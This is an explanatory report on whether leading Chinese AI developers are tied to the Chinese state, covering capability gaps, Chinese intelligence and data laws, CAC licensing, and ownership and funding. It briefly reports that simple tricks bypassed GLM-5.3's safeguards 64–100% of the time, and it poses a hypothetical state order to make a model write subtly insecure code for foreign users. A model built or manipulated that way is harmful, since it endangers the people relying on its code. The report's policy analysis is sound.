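# Would a leading Chinese AI developer be tied to the Chinese state, and what could Western governments do?

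## The companies, the Chinese authorities and the scenario

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the world's highest level of capability. In late 2026 the leading frontier labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of them American. A group of Chinese companies is some months behind. These companies operate in a country where the Chinese Communist Party directs the government, the courts and the armed forces. The party-state is the Party and the government bodies it leads, considered as a single system of authority. If one of the Chinese companies caught up with or overtook the American labs, other governments would want to know how far its decisions were its own, and what they could still do about them.

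### The developers

Alibaba and ByteDance are large internet businesses that already had money, data centres and customers when they entered AI. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. They were the most downloaded model family in the world by late 2025, according to *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) in the newsletter Understanding AI. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao. In October 2026, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence singled out Doubao as the Chinese AI app that makes money, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

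The others are start-ups. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew in 2023 out of High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder Liang Wenfeng. Its R1 model of January 2025 first persuaded many people abroad that a Chinese lab could work near the frontier. Moonshot AI, led by Yang Zhilin in Beijing, also dates from 2023 and makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, came out of Tsinghua University's computer science department in 2019 and makes the GLM models. MiniMax, in Shanghai, dates from 2021. Both it and Zhipu listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese corporate filings, found that none of these start-ups began as a state company, though founders, big technology groups and state funds now hold shares in them in varying amounts.

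Most of these developers publish their models' weights, the numerical values learned in training, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

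The leading American labs mostly sell access to models that stay on servers they control. The Chinese companies usually release their models' weights, but they have made exceptions. Alibaba kept its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, closed. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

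### How far behind they are

The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

The measurements from 2026 mostly fall inside that range. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found in July that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before it. In May CAISI had placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, although DeepSeek described the model as roughly equal to current American ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* (2026) cautioned that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that independent measurements showed a steady gap where CAISI saw a widening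 one. By late November the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026), which reported those scores, put the lag at up to nine months and attributed it to tighter rules on renting chips abroad and better American defences against copying.

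By contrast, the Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in Mint put the gap at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. But when both models are near the top of a test, a small difference in points can represent many months of work. The measured gap also depends on which tests are used. Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* (2026). He suspects that the labs tailor their models to the tests, possibly without meaning to.

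That probably explains some of the November gap too. On Artificial Analysis' tests, Anthropic's best model scored about 17% higher than the best Chinese one in June and 38% higher in November. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that labs cannot train on most of it, as PYMNTS noted in *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* (2026). New American models account for part of the increase and the new index for another part, but nobody has separated the two. The strongest claim the 2026 evidence supports is an overall lag of six to ten months.

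The Chinese models are less far behind in cyber capability, meaning skill at finding software weaknesses and building working attacks on them. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2 but still fell well short of the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the top American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 was also given 41 tasks that involved writing attacks on the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. It did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code in any of them, while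 the American models did so in 20 on average.

GLM-5.3, released in August, narrowed the gap again. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had announced five months earlier and kept from general release because of what it could do. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic is a competitor with an interest in the finding, but other estimates of the lag were roughly similar. NIST, the US standards institute that includes CAISI, put it at about four months, as The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Alexander Barry of Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in *Open-weight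 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models to be safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The gap has changed only a little, but it offers less safety because these models can now build complete attacks and anyone can download them.

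### Who has a say over the companies

The Party leadership sets the direction. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) recounts that Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, called for "self-reliance" in AI hardware and software at an April 2025 study session of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns this direction into plans. Its 2017 plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and it has since called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The US House Homeland Security Committee interprets that phrase as a strategy for making other countries dependent.

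The ministries under the State Council have different priorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online services and is mainly concerned with what people can read. A company needs its permission to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and companies filed 238 generative AI services with it in 2024, up from 64 the year before. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy, reviews foreign investment for security, and tends to argue for growth. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also promotes development. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export controls, which would be the obvious tool if Beijing chose to keep its best models in China.

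The agencies bargain over AI rules, and companies take part. In one case traced by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the CAC drafted rules in April 2023 that would have made AI companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, a standard no developer could meet. Chinese scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final rules in July adopted many of their suggestions. The NDRC was listed second among the signatories, a mark of rank in the Chinese system. According to Carnegie, the leadership has alternated since 2017 between loosening control when it feels technologically weak and tightening it when it feels strong.

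A journalist who toured the labs in May 2026 for China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* found that the companies sided with the NDRC but depended on the CAC for their permits. The journalist heard that the CAC was leaving the companies alone for the time being, and that they were rushing to do as much as they could before someone intervened. The remark about the CAC is weak evidence because it comes from a single late-night conversation and the companies wanted to impress their visitors.

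The security services and the armed forces are separate from this economic bargaining. The security services, mainly the Ministry of State Security (intelligence and counter-intelligence) and the Ministry of Public Security (the police), have an interest in the companies' secrets and data and in using the models. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is a possible customer and answers to the Party's Central Military Commission rather than to the State Council. Neither the security services nor the PLA publish much about their dealings with AI companies.

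Start-ups often deal with local governments before any other part of the state. Local governments compete with one another to support companies by running investment funds, building research parks, setting up state-backed laboratories and handing out vouchers for computing power. They also supervise companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screen investors before allowing them to meet the company's leaders.

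### Three degrees of tie

With so many authorities about, "tied to the state" can mean a good deal or rather little. It helps to distinguish three degrees.

- *The state can compel the company in a given case.* Officials demand a set of data, a deletion or a delay, and the company obeys. Otherwise it decides for itself what to build and whom to serve.
- *The state steers the company's strategy.* Through rules, money, permits and informal instructions, officials influence what the company researches, whose chips it buys, who may invest in it and whether it publishes its models. Its owners and managers still run it.
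- *The state runs the company.* It has nationalised it, which means taking over its ownership or its management, or has merged it into a national project alongside other labs.

Each degree requires different evidence. A statute can establish that the state may compel a company. Choices that cost the company money and suit the government would be evidence of steering. Who appoints the managers and allocates the computing power would help show whether the state controls the whole business. The degree can also vary from one matter to another within the same company. Even on political content, where the CAC's authority is clearest, the journalist from China Chatbot found that models from Z.ai and Moonshot discussed China's human rights record more readily than those from Alibaba and DeepSeek. The journalist guessed that company culture explained more of the difference than the regulator did.

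The degree of state control determines several practical matters for a foreign government, including who gets the model. If the state can only compel the company to cooperate, the PLA may obtain a copy on demand, but a bank in Frankfurt may also get one because the company still wants customers. If the state steers the company, it might publish its model's weights one year and stop the next when policy changes. If the state runs the lab, officials decide who can use the model, and they would presumably give priority to the government's own use.

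Who can stop a dangerous project also depends on how much control the state has. Z.ai announced that it was delaying GLM-5.3, and customers, investors and fellow scientists may be able to persuade a company that can make that decision itself. The managers of a national project could not halt it without the Party leadership's permission. State control affects negotiations too. An independent company can sign a safety commitment and mostly keep it, though the state could override it. A commitment from a company steered by the state means little unless the officials steering it agree, and for a state-run lab, the only party to negotiate with is Beijing.

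### Two versions of the scenario

In the milder version of the scenario, Chinese and American labs stay within a month or two of each other and take turns in the lead, and the Chinese companies keep publishing their weights. Everyone then has a model near the best in the world, including the PLA, Western firms and criminals. Defenders would have almost no time to prepare. AISI describes the present lag as a window in which defenders with the best closed models can repair software before attackers get equivalent ones. Anthropic used that window in 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues.

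The scenario is harder if a Chinese company has a clear lead and keeps its best model unpublished. There would again be a window for finding flaws in Western software first, but only the company and whomever the party-state let in could use it, and they could report the flaws or keep them secret. Foreign governments might not know how large the lead was, since every measurement above depends on outsiders being able to run the model. How closely the company is tied to the state matters most in this case, because it determines who holds the strongest AI in the world. At parity, it mainly affects what the company builds into its models and whether it publishes the next one.

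Neither version describes late 2026, and there are good reasons to doubt that either is close. Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), argues that Americans keep mistaking China's ambitions for achievements. She grants that China has plentiful electricity and many engineers, but says it is held back by advanced chips and memory, where it remains far behind. RAND expected China to stay "at least a close second". Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, also has limits, because a follower that has caught up has little left to copy.

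The scenario could still happen without China speeding up. Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if democracies slowed development by more than their lead. A long pause or a serious setback on the American side could use up a lead of six to ten months.

Western governments would not respond as one either. Washington, Brussels, London, Tokyo and The Hague have different powers and stand to lose different things, and they sometimes treat each other as outsiders. On June 12th 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and the company switched the model off for everyone until the start of July. On June 13th Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, with weights that anyone could download. Hindustan Times observed that part of the model's appeal to users outside America was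 that the American government could not take it away.

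## What Chinese law obliges an AI company to do

Statutes can establish the weakest of the three ties, the power to compel a company in a given case. Several Chinese security laws give that power to the police, the intelligence services and, in part, the armed forces. Separate rules let the CAC decide which AI services the public may use.

### The duty to assist intelligence work

Foreign governments most often cite Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). It requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require organisations and citizens to give "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". Article 8 commits intelligence work to respecting human rights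 and protecting the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.

Article 5 lists three bodies as intelligence agencies: the state security organs, the intelligence branches of the police, and military intelligence. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* stresses that military intelligence takes direction only from the Central Military Commission. A request from the PLA therefore need not pass through a civilian ministry. Under Article 16, officers with the required papers may question people and retrieve files, materials and objects. Article 17 lets them requisition communications equipment and buildings, for which they must pay. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

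The National Intelligence Law does not define "intelligence work". Tanner noted in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) that it relies on Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" concept of national security, which includes the economy, technology and culture. A May 2017 draft listed "enterprises" among those who must help, but the final text lists only "organisations". Tanner saw this change as a softening. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, in *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), saw "organisations" as a catch-all that widened the duty. Both treated companies as still covered by the law.

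### Data, networks and counter-espionage

The State Security Law of 2015 is the umbrella law for China's other security statutes. Its Article 77 obliges citizens and organisations to give "necessary support and assistance" to the police, state security and relevant military organs (reproduced in Pieke, Drinhausen and Ohlberg, *Chinese Telecommunication Companies*, 2019).

The *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), translated by Stanford University's DigiChina, is more specific. It defines "data" as any record of information in electronic or other form. Article 35 allows the police and state security to obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes, after "strict approval procedures", and requires organisations to cooperate. A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000 at most), which is very little for a company the size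 of Alibaba. The penalties are heavier for giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without approval. In serious cases, a company can be fined 5m yuan and lose its business licence.

Article 30 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) requires network operators to give the police and state security "technical support and assistance" in protecting national security and investigating crimes. Network operators include practically any company that runs an online service. This version of the law took effect on January 1st 2026, but the duty is older. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* notes that the amendments left operators' obligations unchanged. They raised fines and extended the law's reach to conduct abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). A new Article 3, translated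 in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, puts cybersecurity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The new Article 20 promises state support for AI research and computing infrastructure and calls for closer monitoring of AI risks, but it is a statement of policy and does not itself require a lab to do anything.

Counter-espionage law covers fewer cases, because it concerns investigations of spying, but it leaves less room for refusal. Under the 2014 version, organisations "must not refuse" to give investigators information. Implementing rules from 2017 treated a refusal to help as intent to obstruct, according to The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*. A 2023 revision widened the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to cover any documents, data or items related to national security,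 according to *Safeguarding Our Future*, a notice to American companies from the US intelligence director's office (ODNI). An unpublished model could plausibly count as such an item, which would make it dangerous for an employee to show one to a foreign evaluator.

ODNI also describes a 2021 rule on software flaws, which matters more now that AI models can find such flaws in large numbers. Companies must report flaws in their own systems and software to the authorities, and may not publish or share them overseas until officials have assessed them. ODNI warns that this could give the state time to exploit the flaws first. The rule is looser for flaws in other companies' products. Whoever finds one may tell the maker, but may not pass unpublished details to anyone else abroad.

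### The dispute over Article 7

On the broad reading, Article 7 creates a general duty that no company can decline. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) argues that Huawei or TikTok would break Chinese law by refusing a demand from the intelligence services, whatever they have promised foreign customers.

Defenders of the law emphasise the words "in accordance with the law". They argue that a company must help only where a statute authorises the request, and that Article 8 protects the company's lawful interests even then. Gu Bin, a law professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, argued that Article 7 "does not authorize pre-emptive spying" and that intelligence work must be defensive, as quoted in The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law*. There is little support in the law's text for the claim that intelligence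 work must be defensive. Article 2 provides for intelligence work to inform major national decisions, and Article 10 provides for the agencies to operate at home and abroad. Tanner saw the law as a shift from defence to offence for similar reasons.

Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, paid for the fullest statement of the narrow reading. Western governments were then deciding whether to keep its equipment out of their 5G networks. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun wrote a 37-page opinion, which Huawei submitted to the US Federal Communications Commission in May 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, set out four of its claims:

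- No law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor, meaning a hidden way into a network.
- Chinese law protects a company's legitimate interests.
- Subsidiaries and employees outside China are beyond the Intelligence Law's territorial reach.
- Officials may demand help with counter-terrorism and counter-espionage only for clear and specific goals.

The opinion had some Western backing. Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania submitted a statement largely supporting Huawei, according to a rival expert quoted in the blog post *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*. Clifford Chance, a London law firm, called Zhong Lun's analysis sound but said that it was not itself authorised to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* adds that Clifford Chance's review carried a disclaimer that it should not be treated as a legal opinion on Chinese law. Sinopsis also pointed out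 that one of the opinion's two authors belongs to the Communist Party, though that does not make his argument wrong. The more serious problem is that Chinese lawyers who openly contradict the Party can lose their licences or their freedom, so a Chinese firm could hardly have reached the opposite conclusion in public.

Pieke and colleagues, writing for the Berlin research institute MERICS, accepted the opinion's central point that Chinese law does not explicitly order manufacturers to hack their own products. They objected that Zhong Lun had left out the State Security Law of 2015 and ignored how officials behave in practice. Lester Ross, a partner at the American firm WilmerHale in Beijing, told Yang that the point about backdoors was "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate. Donald Clarke of George Washington University, the rival expert in the blog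 post, added that the opinion does not cover what provincial and local governments might demand. This is a considerable gap for AI start-ups, which often deal with local officials first.

The two sides disagree most about demands that reach outside China. A Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs said in 2019 that Beijing asks companies to obey local law in other countries. But Mannheimer Swartling found nothing in the Intelligence Law's wording to stop it from applying to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries or to Chinese citizens living overseas. The firm read an English translation in the light of international law and did not offer an interpretation under Chinese domestic law.

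Which side is right about whether Chinese law reaches abroad may not matter much, because a Chinese parent can appoint and dismiss the managers of its foreign subsidiaries, and the agencies can instruct the parent. If an AI company trains on rented servers overseas, the engineers who control those servers may be in Hangzhou. ByteDance differs because its ultimate parent is registered in the Cayman Islands. Clarke said in U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *Interview with Donald Clarke* that he was puzzled about what legal jurisdiction China could claim over ByteDance's sale of a subsidiary, although the company's business in China exposes it to pressure anyway.

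### Challenging a request in court

The narrow reading depends on someone other than the agency being able to enforce "in accordance with the law". A company that thinks a demand exceeds the agency's powers can file a complaint under Article 27 of the Intelligence Law, which requires the authorities to investigate promptly and forbids retaliation. But Tanner observed that the company might have to complain to the same agency that made the demand. He found no procedure in the law for suspending an improper demand or suing over one.

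Reynolds, in *US Legal Expert*, reports on a rebuttal that Huawei commissioned. It argued that the company could sue under China's general law on suits against government bodies, and it cited a public directory with millions of cases in which firms had sought relief. Firms do have that right, but the same law bars suits over acts of state in fields such as defence and foreign affairs, and an official order normally stays in force while the court considers the case. The millions of cases also prove little about intelligence requests. A partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang that there was no such case and that "China does not have such a litigation path". Zhong Lun replied that such disputes are rare, so the lack of a published precedent is normal.

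Even if a court agreed to hear the company, it would be unlikely to rule against the security services. Chinese courts "are an arm of the state", Clarke told Reynolds, and the Party does not accept that any institution can be independent of its leadership. In the later interview he said that judges try to minimise social disruption and treat the letter of the law as secondary. Money and good lawyers are not reliable protection either. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, disappeared from view for several months after he criticised financial regulators.

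The broad reading therefore better predicts what would happen if an officer made a demand, even though the narrow reading is closer to what the statutes expressly authorise. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, told Yang that a company that refused the state would face consequences "be they legal or more sinister". Managers could still bargain, much as AI companies got the CAC to soften its 2023 draft rules. They might ask for the paperwork, offer less than the agency wanted or delay. They would rely on their usefulness and connections, since a court would be unlikely to back them.

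It is unknown how often agencies make such requests. Huawei said in 2018 that no government had ever asked it to do intelligence work. There are documented cases of data demands on other companies. In the best-known case, a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison in 2005 after Yahoo provided information about his emails.

### Permission to serve the public

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) deals with AI companies before their products reach the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for people in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes nearly every general chatbot, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. This is officially a filing,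 but it works as a licence because providers wait for the CAC to accept it before they launch.

The company submits its documents to the CAC's provincial office, which passes them on to Beijing. They include the company's own security assessment, user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials also test the model. A technical standard from February 2024 set the pass marks and listed 31 risks to test for, from incitement to subvert state power to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. Testers had to draw at least 1,000 questions from the company's bank, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It could refuse no more than 5% of a second set that it ought to answer, so a company could not pass by having its model refuse every political question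 about China.

After launch, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from, how much there is and how the algorithm works, and the provider must give them the technical help they need. If the provider breaks the rules, the authorities can suspend the service. The standard filing does not include the model's weights.

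The Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A lab could therefore train even the strongest model in the world and use it for its own research without filing it with the CAC. The same applies to a service sold only abroad. The Measures also have no specific rule on publishing weights, where China's controls on technology exports may matter more. The security laws have no comparable exemption, and the intelligence services can demand access to a model that was never filed with the CAC.

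### A request for unpublished weights

Suppose a state security bureau asks a lab in Hangzhou for the weights of its newest model, which the lab has not released.

Article 35 of the Data Security Law best fits a demand for model weights. There is no public ruling on whether weights count as data, but the law defines data so broadly that it is hard to see how they would not. The bureau would need internal approval and either a national security purpose or a criminal investigation. If it described the task as intelligence work, it could also use Articles 14 and 16 of the Intelligence Law. It would probably want the lab's software and some of its engineers' time to run the model well, and Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law provides for technical support. Article 35 mentions only the police and state security, so military intelligence would have to rely on other provisions, such as the Intelligence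 Law and Article 77 of the State Security Law.

Zhong Lun's arguments would not help the lab much, because the bureau is asking for a copy of a file in China, not for a backdoor or spying abroad. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing law firm, told Yang that Huawei "cannot refuse" to cooperate on national security and investigations. Other lawyers thought data stored in China would be especially hard to withhold.

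The dispute over Article 7 would matter more if the bureau wanted the lab to alter the model, for example to make it write subtly insecure code for foreign customers. None of these laws expressly authorises such an order, but the lab would have no reliable way to block one on those grounds.

The managers are the only people who could easily object. They could ask to see the approval, or propose running the bureau's queries on the company's own servers instead of handing over the weights. They could claim compensation under Article 25 of the Intelligence Law, which covers property lost through helping intelligence work, though a copied model would be hard to value. Local officials with money in the company might speak on its behalf. Outside investors and foreign customers would probably never hear of the request.

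Article 7 requires the lab to keep the handover of a model secret, and Article 29 provides for the detention or prosecution of anyone who leaks state secrets connected with intelligence work. Even Zhipu and MiniMax, which have public shareholders in Hong Kong, could hardly announce a handover. Customers would notice nothing, because the lab would keep its own copy of the model and could go on selling the same products. A foreign government would probably find out only from its own spies or a defector, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that no handover has happened.

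## Who owns, funds and supplies the companies

China's security laws apply to a company regardless of who owns it, so an intelligence agency can demand a copy of a model without holding any shares. Ownership matters more for setting a company's strategy or running it, because shareholders can elect directors and directors can dismiss managers. The state can also gain influence by supplying money, customers and computing power.

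### Shares, votes and board seats

A shareholder's economic interest is its claim on the company's profits and on the proceeds if the business is sold. Votes let it help elect directors and approve big changes such as mergers. A board seat gives it a say in strategy and access to internal papers. These rights usually come together, but founders and investors can agree to separate them. Shares with extra votes gave MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, 72.1% of the votes when the company listed in January 2026. According to WireScreen, vehicles belonging to him held only 22.7% of its shares after a share sale that July. A state fund could likewise have a veto over a lab with 1% of its shares, or no say with 10%.

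WireScreen traced the share registers of five start-ups: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun, a Shanghai developer founded in 2023. When a shareholder was a fund or company, the analysts looked up its owners, and then those owners' owners, until they reached people or government offices. For example, if a city government owns 40% of a fund that owns 10% of a lab, the city's "look-through" stake in the lab is 4%. The results below come from the registers and listing documents as they stood on August 6th 2026.

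| Company | Founders' position | Government bodies' share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng has an economic interest of 81.6% | 0.28% |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% | 18.1%, all through funds and partnerships |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together hold 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie controls it through extra votes | No figure |
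| StepFun | Updated register pending | State investors joined in January 2026, percentages pending |

Chinese filings cover only companies registered in mainland China. Most of these start-ups began with a holding company abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, that sat above a Chinese operating company. WireScreen's percentages describe the Chinese company and may differ from shares in the whole group, except for MiniMax, whose listed parent publishes its own register. Chinese regulators have been pressing companies to give up their foreign holding companies. StepFun dismantled its foreign structure in April 2026, and Moonshot is reportedly considering doing the same before a Hong Kong listing. That would put its top company under Chinese jurisdiction, unlike ByteDance's Cayman parent.

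None of Moonshot's thirteen direct shareholders is a government body, but WireScreen traced the funds back and found eighteen government bodies with indirect stakes. The national pension fund holds 7.4%, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7% and the State Council's asset commission 1.3%. The smallest holder is a district office with 0.1%. WireScreen recorded state enterprises (4.5%) and government guidance funds (3.6%) separately and did not add them to the total.

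The 18.1% is better evidence of who financed Moonshot than of who directs it. A pension fund that invests through a venture fund normally leaves the voting to the venture fund's managers, and eighteen offices from different cities and levels of government have no obvious way to act together. Yang has a majority in any case. Alibaba may have more influence than any of the government bodies. Press estimates of its stake in Moonshot range from the mid-teens to 36%, though Moonshot has never confirmed one. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, has invested in all five start-ups and Alibaba in three, although both build competing models.

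### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

Until 2026 Liang's hedge fund paid for all of DeepSeek's work. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* attributes his change of mind about taking outside investment to competitors hiring away his researchers. Once outside investors had put a price on the company, it could offer staff share options with a known value.

DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June 2026 and raised about 51bn yuan ($7.4bn), of which Liang contributed roughly 20bn himself. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, outside investors, including Tencent and the battery maker CATL, put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, gave up voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years. The exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund that bought about 1bn yuan of shares directly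 in DeepSeek and kept its voting rights. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* reports that the fund was also free to sell, but adds that Reuters could not verify the terms and that DeepSeek did not comment.

The reported terms do not support CIW's argument that the state fund's vote gives Beijing direct governance of DeepSeek's model plans, licensing and foreign deals. The fund holds a fraction of 1% and Liang, the founder, holds more than 80%, so the fund cannot block his decisions unless its agreement includes a veto, and nobody has reported one. A direct stake more plausibly gives the fund access to company records and a reason to be in regular contact with Liang. People familiar with the deal said that the fund had at one point planned to lead the round, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*.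 It ended up providing 2% of the money. Liang was rich enough and in enough demand to keep the state's stake small.

State investors played a much larger part in October, when DeepSeek raised another 105.5bn yuan. *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网), relays the breakdown first reported in The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. State investors supplied 27% of the new money. They included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two investment banks, each of which put in between 2bn and 8bn yuan. The state AI fund added 1bn. DeepSeek doubled its target partway through the round, reportedly because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive and it feared that an AI bubble might burst.

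The published figures for state money in DeepSeek range from 0.28% to 27%, but they measure different things and fit together:

- In June the state fund provided 1bn of about 51bn yuan, or 2% of the round. At the valuation of a little over $50bn, that bought 0.28% of the company.
- In October state investors provided 27% of 105.5bn yuan, or about 28.5bn.
- Over both rounds, they provided about 29.5bn of 156.5bn yuan, or 19% of the money raised.

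These figures differ from the state's present share of DeepSeek, which is roughly 5% if state investors own 27% of the investment vehicle for the second round. Registry records reported in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) show that the vehicle holds 17.3% of the company, which would give state investors about 4.7%. The fund's diluted June stake makes up the rest. The total would be higher if it included partly state-backed companies such as the chipmaker SMIC, which the breakdown lists as an industrial investor although the state's semiconductor fund has backed it.

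If Liang bought nothing in the second round, his economic interest would have fallen to about 67%. It is not clear who votes the 17.3%, or whether the new investors accepted the same terms as those in June. Even if all of them could vote, the state would hold too small a share to outvote him. The state's leverage over DeepSeek is more likely to come from the next round. A company that spends tens of billions of yuan on chips will need more money, and state-owned telecoms groups and insurers are among the few investors in China with that much to invest.

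### Small stakes with special rights

A state investor can have influence without a large stake. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, studied fifteen companies that the Chinese government named "AI national champions" between 2017 and 2019, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. They used company constitutions, annual reports, procurement contracts and policy documents, along with press reports and a few interviews. State-owned equity averaged 6.17%. Cheng and Lim write that the state owns shares in three of the companies, but their table shows five, and the average includes all five.

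The speech-recognition company iFlytek shows how a minority shareholder can gain a say in a company's strategy without controlling it. A subsidiary of China Mobile agreed to buy 15% of iFlytek, a stake that had fallen to about 12% by 2021. The deal required iFlytek to set up a strategy committee with at least one director nominated by the subsidiary. The committee advises on long-term plans, large investments and research priorities. China Mobile promised not to increase its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders.

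A golden share, officially a "special management share", is a holding of about 1% that gives a state-affiliated body powers such as a veto over investment plans or the appointment of executives, and often a seat on the board. The Party first proposed golden shares in 2013 for state-owned media companies and later extended them to private internet platforms. According to Cheng and Lim, a fund controlled by the CAC has bought golden shares in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. In 2021 a company backed by the CAC's fund took a 1% golden share in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance has said that the stake is required for its Chinese media licences and has no bearing on its business abroad.

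These shares are in particular subsidiaries, so a veto at one of Alibaba's media businesses does not automatically extend to the team that trains Qwen. No golden share is publicly known at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax. The state fund's stake in DeepSeek is small enough to resemble one, but it reportedly carries ordinary voting rights.

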